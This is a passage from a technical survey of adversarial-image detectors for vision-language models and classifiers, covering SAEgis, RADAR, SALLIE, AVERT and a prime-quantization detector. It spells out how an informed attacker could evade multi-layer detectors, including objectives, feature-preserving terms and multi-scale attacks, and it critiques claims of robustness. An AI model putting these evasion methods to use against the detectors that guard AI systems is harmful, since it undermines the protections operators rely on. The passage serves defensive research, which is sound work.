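Using all three layers caught seven more attacks than block 0 alone, without raising the number of false alarms. Nearly all of the gain came from adding the projection layer, which was the weakest on its own. Adding block 10 to block 0 lowered recall, and adding it to the best pair, block 0 and the projection layer, only removed one false alarm.

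Block 10 alone caught 56 attacks and the projection layer alone caught 30, so separately they could have caught at most 86 different images. Together they caught 88, including at least two that neither layer caught alone.

Averaging the counts from two layers can catch an adversarial image that each layer misses alone, because it reduces the random variation among clean images. Suppose the counts for clean images follow a normal distribution at each layer, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. A 2% false positive rate then requires a threshold of about 8.1 at each layer. If the two counts vary independently, their average has a standard deviation of 1.4, and the threshold falls to 6.9. The combined test therefore flags an image that scores 7.5 at both layers, while neither single-layer test does.

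The ensemble's effect on false alarms was less predictable when the dataset changed. Over all twelve combinations of datasets and attacks, the single layer and the ensemble each flagged about 8% of clean images, four times the 2% target. When the designers selected features on natural images and tested on medical ones, the ensemble reduced false alarms from about 10% to between 3% and 4%. In the other direction, it raised them from about 5% to 12%. The largest drop was from 41% to 13% (LLaVA to medical, SSA-CWA), and the largest rise was from 2% to 19% (medical to NIPS17, M-Attack).

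These errors arise partly because the threshold was set using clean images from the old dataset. An operator could reset it using clean images from the new source, as RLT's designers did for pixelated pictures. This would require no new adversarial images, but with a higher threshold the detector would also miss some attacks.

### An attacker who knows about SAEgis

SAEgis's designers did not test an attacker who knows the detector. None of their attacks tries to keep the selected features inactive, so all the results are static. An informed attacker would have to solve

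$$\min_{x'}\; L(x',t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar N(x')\le\bar\tau,\;\; \lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

where L measures how far the model is from giving the attacker's chosen answer t, N̄ is the average count over the three layers, and τ̄ is its threshold. The count gives PGD no useful gradient, because a feature is either active or not. The attacker could instead lower the total activation of the selected features,

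$$\sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{|T_\ell|}\sum_{t\in T_\ell}\sum_{i\in S_\ell}a_{i,t}(x')$$

which changes smoothly while they are active. (In this sum, t is an image token and ℓ is a layer.) The search could then alternate between the answer and the features, as in the selective attack on Dense-Layer-Analysis.

The attacker has to change what the language model receives, so the projection layer's activations must change too. But the attacker can make that change through any of the 32,512 features that SAEgis doesn't count. SAEgis identified the 256 features it does count using attacks that weren't designed to avoid them.

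Keeping the list of selected features secret would offer limited protection. The designers plan to release the SAEs' weights, and an attacker could repeat the feature selection with other images. The selected features overlap substantially across the three datasets, so the attacker's list would probably resemble the defender's.

Results from Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models*, suggest that preserving features makes detection harder. They attacked models that discard or merge image tokens to save computation, and tested a detector that monitors the vision encoder, projection layer and language model. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector caught 80.1% of images from an attack that only reduced the model's attention to important tokens. When they added a term to the attack that kept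 those tokens' features close to their original directions, the detector caught 49.7%. The term was meant to preserve correct answers when the model used all its tokens. An attacker trying to evade the detector could apply similar terms at every stage it monitors.

### Other detectors from 2026

*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest counterpart with a claimed adaptive result. It offers four distance-based scores. The LID version applies Ma and colleagues' layer-by-layer detector to vision-language models. In models with a joint image-text encoder, that encoder supplies another score. The other three use only the image encoder's output.

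Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also claim reliable detection under adaptive attacks. This would support combining layers only if the LID version itself withstood a strong attack. Such an attack would need to avoid the problem of changing neighbours, which made the first adaptive test of LID misleading, and include the high-confidence images that later evaded LID.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, also examine attackers who know about the detector. But their detector compares only the final image embedding with many text prompts, so their results can't show whether a detector that uses several layers is harder to evade than one that uses a single layer.

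*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) combines results from several layers. At each layer of the language model, it finds the stored examples most similar to the input and computes the share that are malicious, then averages these shares over a range of layers. Its image tests use pictures that carry malicious instructions, including instructions written as visible text, so they don't measure resistance to small perturbations. With Phi-3.5, it caught all 646 attack images and flagged 11% of harmless ones. With Gemma-3, it missed all 140 images from one source. The best range of layers was 8–15 for Phi-3.5 and 17–33 for Gemma-3.

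AVERT uses the model's written answer as further evidence. It finds unusual directions in the activations of every layer's attention heads, removes them, and measures whether the original answer becomes much less likely. It also checks whether the answer would be just as likely after an unrelated question. If either test suggests an attack, the model answers again without those directions. Across four models, this reduced the average attack success rate from 86–90% to at most 0.6% when attackers knew the model but not the defence.

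Work on text-only models suggests that a fixed choice of layers may not be enough. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks make harmful and harmless prompts effectively inseparable at a single layer. It argues that a fixed set of layers is also brittle, because the layers where a prompt looks malicious vary with the model and the attack. It proposes following the prompt's path through every layer.

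## What an informed attacker gains or loses when more layers are fused

SAEgis caught more attacks with three layers than with its best single layer, but none of the attackers knew which layers it monitored. An informed attacker has to keep every monitored layer looking normal while changing the model's answer. The difficulty each added layer creates depends on how the detector combines the layers, and linear algebra gives a first estimate of it.

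### Counting constraints

The following argument is elementary and is not taken from a published paper. Take a CIFAR image, which has 3,072 values. Let a be the gradient of the classifier's loss on the attacker's target label, and let b₁ to b_m be the gradients of the suspicion scores at m layers. A very small step δ changes the loss by a·δ and the i-th score by b_i·δ. The attacker wants

$$a\cdot\delta < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad b_1\cdot\delta = b_2\cdot\delta = \dots = b_m\cdot\delta = 0$$

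The loss gradient a is a weighted sum of the score gradients plus a remainder a⊥ at right angles to all of them. If a⊥ isn't zero, the step −a⊥ lowers the loss and leaves every score unchanged. The attacker is stuck only when a⊥ is zero, meaning that a lies in the span of the score gradients, because any step that leaves the scores unchanged then also leaves the loss unchanged.

A detector that fuses its layers into one score, as logistic regression does, has one score gradient, so it imposes one constraint however many layers it uses. Using m separate tests, each able to reject the image, imposes m constraints. For a three-value example, let a = (3, 1, 1), b₁ = (1, 0, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1, 0).

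| Detector | Best step | Fall in loss for a step of length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | along (−3, −1, −1) | 3.3 |
| Sum of the two scores | along (−1, 1, −1) | 1.7 |
| Two separate tests | along (0, 0, −1) | 1.0 |

Against the sum, the attacker lowers the first score and raises the second by the same amount. Separate tests prevent that trade.

Two tests constrain most of the directions in a three-dimensional space but very few in a 3,072-dimensional one. If all the gradients pointed in random directions, fifty tests would slow the fall in the loss by only about 1%. Real gradients are not random, and RLT's recovery score conflicted so strongly with fooling the classifier that this single constraint removed about a third of each attack step. A designer should therefore care more about how strongly a layer's score conflicts with the attack than about how many layers the detector uses.

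Separate tests also put the defender at a disadvantage, because their false alarms add up. To keep the total false positive rate of ten independent tests at 5%, the designer has to set each one to about 0.5%. These looser thresholds let the attacker's features stray further from normal at every layer without being flagged.

Like the projection in the orthogonal attack, the argument ignores curvature, so it holds only for very small steps. Even if there is a free direction at every step, the label may not change before the perturbation budget runs out. Randomness and non-differentiable operations can also hide the useful directions from the attacker without removing them.

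Counting constraints can't establish that a particular detector will fail at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Showing that requires running an attack, such as the selective and orthogonal attacks that evaded Dense-Layer-Analysis every time at that budget. Counting constraints also describes voting schemes poorly. CrossMax requires the attacker to fool several layers but not all of them, and it kept about 11% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the corrected attack.

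### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves a result that holds for any detector, regardless of which features it uses or how it combines them. Treat the classifier and detector as one system f that returns either a class or "reject". The system fails on a clean image x with label y if it rejects or misclassifies x, or if some image within distance ε of x gets a wrong class without being rejected. Suppose f fails on a share α of images. Tramèr uses f to build a new classifier g, which handles an input z as follows.

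1. Run f on z. If f returns a class, return that class.
2. If f rejects z, search every image within ε/2 of z for one that f accepts, and return its class.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose f does not fail on a clean image x, and an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to z. If f accepts z, it returns the right class, because z is within ε of x. If f rejects z, the search will find an image that f accepts, because x itself is accepted and is within ε/2 of z. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of z, so by the triangle inequality it is within ε of x, and f again returns the right class. The new classifier therefore errs on at most a share α of images under any attack of size ε/2.

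This classifier is impractical to run because, with 8-bit pixels and a search radius of 4/255, it might have to check about 10^2,931 versions of a single CIFAR image. The result is still useful for checking claims about detectors. If a detector really leaves no undetected adversarial images within 8/255, then a classifier that is robust at 4/255 exists, though running it may take an impractical amount of computation. Progress on robust classification has been slow despite years of research, so a detection claim that implies a large jump deserves suspicion. Tramèr applied this check to more than a dozen published detectors and found that most of the claims implied robustness far beyond that of the best known classifiers.

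The proof leaves robust detection possible, but shows that it can be easier than robust classification only in needing much less computation. The strong version of the multi-layer hypothesis, that every image which fools the classifier leaves marks in earlier layers, is therefore a much larger claim than it first appears.

### Layers and scales as tools for the attacker

Extra layers can also help the attacker directly. Yu, Gao and Xu (2021), in *LAFEAT*, attacked defended classifiers through their intermediate features. They froze the classifier, attached small classifiers to its hidden layers and trained them to predict the label from the features there. The attack then followed the gradient of a weighted sum of the losses from these added classifiers and the real output. If a perturbation pushes the hidden features towards a wrong class in the early layers, the later layers can do little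 to correct them.

Yu and colleagues reported that this attack was stronger than the best existing ones on a wide range of defences and needed less computation. They attacked classifiers, not detectors, but their method is relevant to any defence that adds predictions at several depths. An attacker normally has to train the added classifiers, but the multi-resolution self-ensemble already includes trained ones, and the blocks in U-CAN could serve the same purpose.

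Attackers can also use several scales. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses an image pyramid to make perturbations that transfer better from one network to another. Its method, Segmented Gaussian Pyramid (SGP), blurs the image and then drops every second row, every second column, or both. A 300×300 image gives copies of 150×300, 300×150 and 150×150 pixels. SGP then repeats the process on the smallest copy, for a total of seven images including the original.

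At each step, the attacker enlarges the copies to the original size, computes the loss gradient through each of the seven versions and averages the gradients. Averaging gives little weight to a perturbation that works on only one version, so the attack tends to produce perturbations that survive blurring and shrinking. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence benefits when fine perturbations disappear in the coarse copies, which these are less likely to do.

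Guo and colleagues used four ordinary networks to make adversarial versions of 1,000 ImageNet images, then tested the images on seven defended classifiers, some of which denoise or randomly resize their input. The perturbation budget was 16/255, twice the common one. The table shows the average percentage of attacks that succeeded. Among the attacks, DIM randomly resizes the image, Admix blends in images of other classes, and SSA varies the image's frequency content.

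| Network used to make the images | DIM | Admix | SSA | SGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 13.0 | 28.5 | 29.1 | 32.8 |
| Inception-v4 | 15.4 | 39.9 | 36.0 | 41.1 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 22.2 | 47.2 | 47.3 | 54.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 27.8 | 36.6 | 44.8 | 47.1 |

SGP beat the best alternative by 1.2 to 7.5 points, and it helped more when combined with other methods. For example, adding it to DIM raised the success rate from 13.0% to 46.0% for images made on Inception-v3. Part of that gain may come from extra computation, since SGP needs seven gradients per step.

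None of the seven targets was a detector or compared its results across scales. The experiment shows that an attacker without access to a system can benefit from using several resolutions, but it doesn't measure how well the resulting images would evade a multi-scale detector.

### Training the detector against adaptive attacks

Designers have responded to these problems by training the detector on the attacks meant to defeat it. Metzen and colleagues tried this in 2017, and Lapid and colleagues repeated it with much stronger attacks in a method called RADAR. RADAR's detector is a complete VGG or ResNet network that takes the image as input, not the classifier's hidden layers. Lapid and colleagues first trained it on ordinary PGD images. For the next 20 passes through the data, they used the orthogonal attack to make images meant to fool both the classifier and the current detector, mixed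 these with an equal number of clean images, and updated only the detector.

The table gives averages over six detector networks at 16/255. The ImageNet set had only 50 classes because attacking the detector throughout training takes so much computation.

| | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before RADAR, ordinary PGD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AUROC before RADAR, orthogonal attack | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
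| SR@5 before RADAR, orthogonal attack | 84% | 98% | 98% |
| AUROC after RADAR, orthogonal attack | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SR@5 after RADAR, orthogonal attack | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Before RADAR's extra training, the detectors separated PGD images from clean ones perfectly but ranked nearly every adaptive image as less suspicious than the clean ones. Afterward, they also did well against the selective attack, which they had not been trained on, and most kept an AUROC of at least 0.99 when the attacker targeted a different classifier.

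Tramèr's reduction shows that these are very strong claims. With a ResNet-50 as classifier and detector on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 93.4% and the reported SR@5 was zero. The classifier gets 6.6% of clean images wrong and the detector rejects 5%, which gives a failure rate of at most 11.6% at 16/255. If SR@5 really were zero against every attack, then by that reduction a classifier with at least 88% robust accuracy at 8/255 would exist. The best adversarially trained model in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's comparison had 73.7%.

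A more direct sign that the attacks were too weak is that Lapid and colleagues' detectors generally did better as the perturbation budget grew. At a 5% false positive rate, the system withstood the orthogonal attack on 99.2% of images at ε = 0.01 and on 99.8% at 8/255. But every image allowed at the smaller budget is also allowed at the larger one, so a good attack can't succeed less often at the larger budget. Across the budgets tested, the attack success rate at a 5% false positive rate (SR@5) reached 17% for some detectors on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Where such a rate occurred at a small budget, the true rate at 16/255 must be at least as high, even if the measured rate there was lower.

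The step size may be part of the explanation. Lapid and colleagues set it to 0.03, nearly half the budget of 16/255, which makes fine adjustments difficult. If they kept it for the tests at ε = 0.01, a single signed step would move a pixel value past its limit. After RADAR, the attacker's loss levelled off within a few iterations at a much higher value than before. They took this as evidence of robustness, but a search that gets stuck would produce the same curve.

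A better test would start from the images that succeeded at small budgets, use smaller steps and many restarts, and include images made against separately trained copies of the detector. RADAR may well have made evasion harder, as adversarial training does for classifiers, but it is unknown by how much. Because its detectors take only the image as input, the results also don't show whether the same training would work for a detector that combines several layers.

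### A secret the attacker does not have

The other reply is to hide part of the detector. Tramèr's reduction concerns whether undetected adversarial images exist. Even if they do, secrecy might protect the system by keeping attackers from finding them.

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) combines such a secret with a mathematical guarantee. Its detector compares the classifier's features for an image with those for a "prime-quantized" copy. To make the copy, the detector scales each pixel value to a whole number, rounds it to the prime just below or just above depending on a secret bit for that value, and scales it back. With a scale of 100, a value of 0.38 becomes 38, which is rounded to 37 or 41, giving 0.37 or 0.41.

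The detector then finds the image's nearest neighbours among clean images twice, once by the classifier's features and once by the quantized pixels. An attack should give the image different neighbours in the first space but barely move it in the second. The detector compares the two neighbourhoods using the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which matches two sets of points so that the distances within one are as similar as possible to those within the other. It does this at two scales, meaning neighbourhood sizes rather than image resolutions, using the eight nearest images and three centres that summarise the dataset. A support vector machine uses the six resulting numbers to decide whether the image is adversarial.

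The guarantee rests on three named assumptions:

- the gaps between neighbouring primes stay below a known limit;
- the average squared movement of the features under attack is at most dσ²ε², where d is the number of pixel values and σ² is a constant;
- changing one secret bit changes the difference between two quantized images by at most twice the largest prime gap.

The central bound for an attacked image is

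$$\mathrm{GW}^2 \ge 2\theta(1-\theta)\,(\gamma - D)_+^2$$

Here the image's neighbours in feature space fall into a near group and a far group, θ is the share in the far group, and γ is the gap between the two groups' distances from the image. D is the largest distance between any two of the image's neighbours in the quantized space. The plus sign means a negative difference counts as zero. If θ is ½, γ is 5 and D is 2, the bound is 4.5. If D is 6, the bound is zero, so it provides no guarantee.

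Kaul and colleagues state their final margin between clean and attacked images as the largest of three numbers, one of which is zero. Their guarantee of few errors applies only when the margin is positive, which may be rare on CIFAR-10. In one example, they report a gap γ of 3.567. If distances between quantized images are in ordinary pixel units, as the definitions suggest, D is below 3.567 only when every two neighbours differ by less than about 16/255 in a typical pixel value, and few pairs of different photographs are that similar.

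The claim that the margin grows with the size of the attack also isn't supported by the second assumption, which limits how far an attack can move the features but doesn't require it to move them at all. Kaul and colleagues' explicit expression for γ subtracts the attack's movement, so their lower bound shrinks as ε grows. An attacker can also choose a perturbation that keeps γ small. They acknowledge that their guarantees are local and depend on these assumptions, but "provable" still suggests more than the theorems establish.

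The secret bits barely change the pixel values. With a scale of 10,000, the largest gap between primes is 36, so a secret bit changes a value by at most 0.0036, which is less than one intensity step (1/255). Accuracy hardly changed when the scale was raised from 1,000 to 100 million, even though at 100 million the bits can change a value by only about two millionths. The detector evidently doesn't need much secrecy to work, and an attacker who ignored the rounding when computing gradients would lose very little.

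Against static attacks on CIFAR-10, the detector was more than 95% accurate on 12 of 13 attack types and 85.7% accurate on the other, blurring. On four of the attacks, either neighbourhood size alone was between about 62% and 84% accurate, and combining the two raised accuracy to 97–98%.

For the adaptive test, the attacker knew everything except the secret bits and averaged over random guesses for them. The attack maximised

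$$\ell(f(x'),y) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_b\left[\,w\,D_{\text{CNN}}(x',x) + D_{\text{prime}}^{(b)}(x',x)\right]$$

where ℓ is the classifier's loss on the correct label and b stands for the secret bits. The two terms in the brackets measure how far the altered image's features have moved from the original's in each space. The "cross-space" attack sets w to 1. The "multi-scale consistency" attack adds a second term for global features, but that term is identical to the first, so it only sets w to 2. Detection stayed between 84% and 90% on CIFAR-10 and two sets of small greyscale images.

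This attack optimizes the wrong objective. Its penalty discourages changes to the features from which the classifier computes its label, so a larger w makes the classifier harder to fool. The detector checks only whether the two neighbourhoods relate to each other as they do for clean images, so the attacker doesn't need to preserve the image's original features, which the detector has no access to. Even so, the attack lowered detection by roughly ten points.

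A direct attack would minimise the support vector machine's score, averaged over random bits, and replace the choice of neighbours with a smooth approximation. That score combines all six numbers, so the attacker would again face a single constraint.
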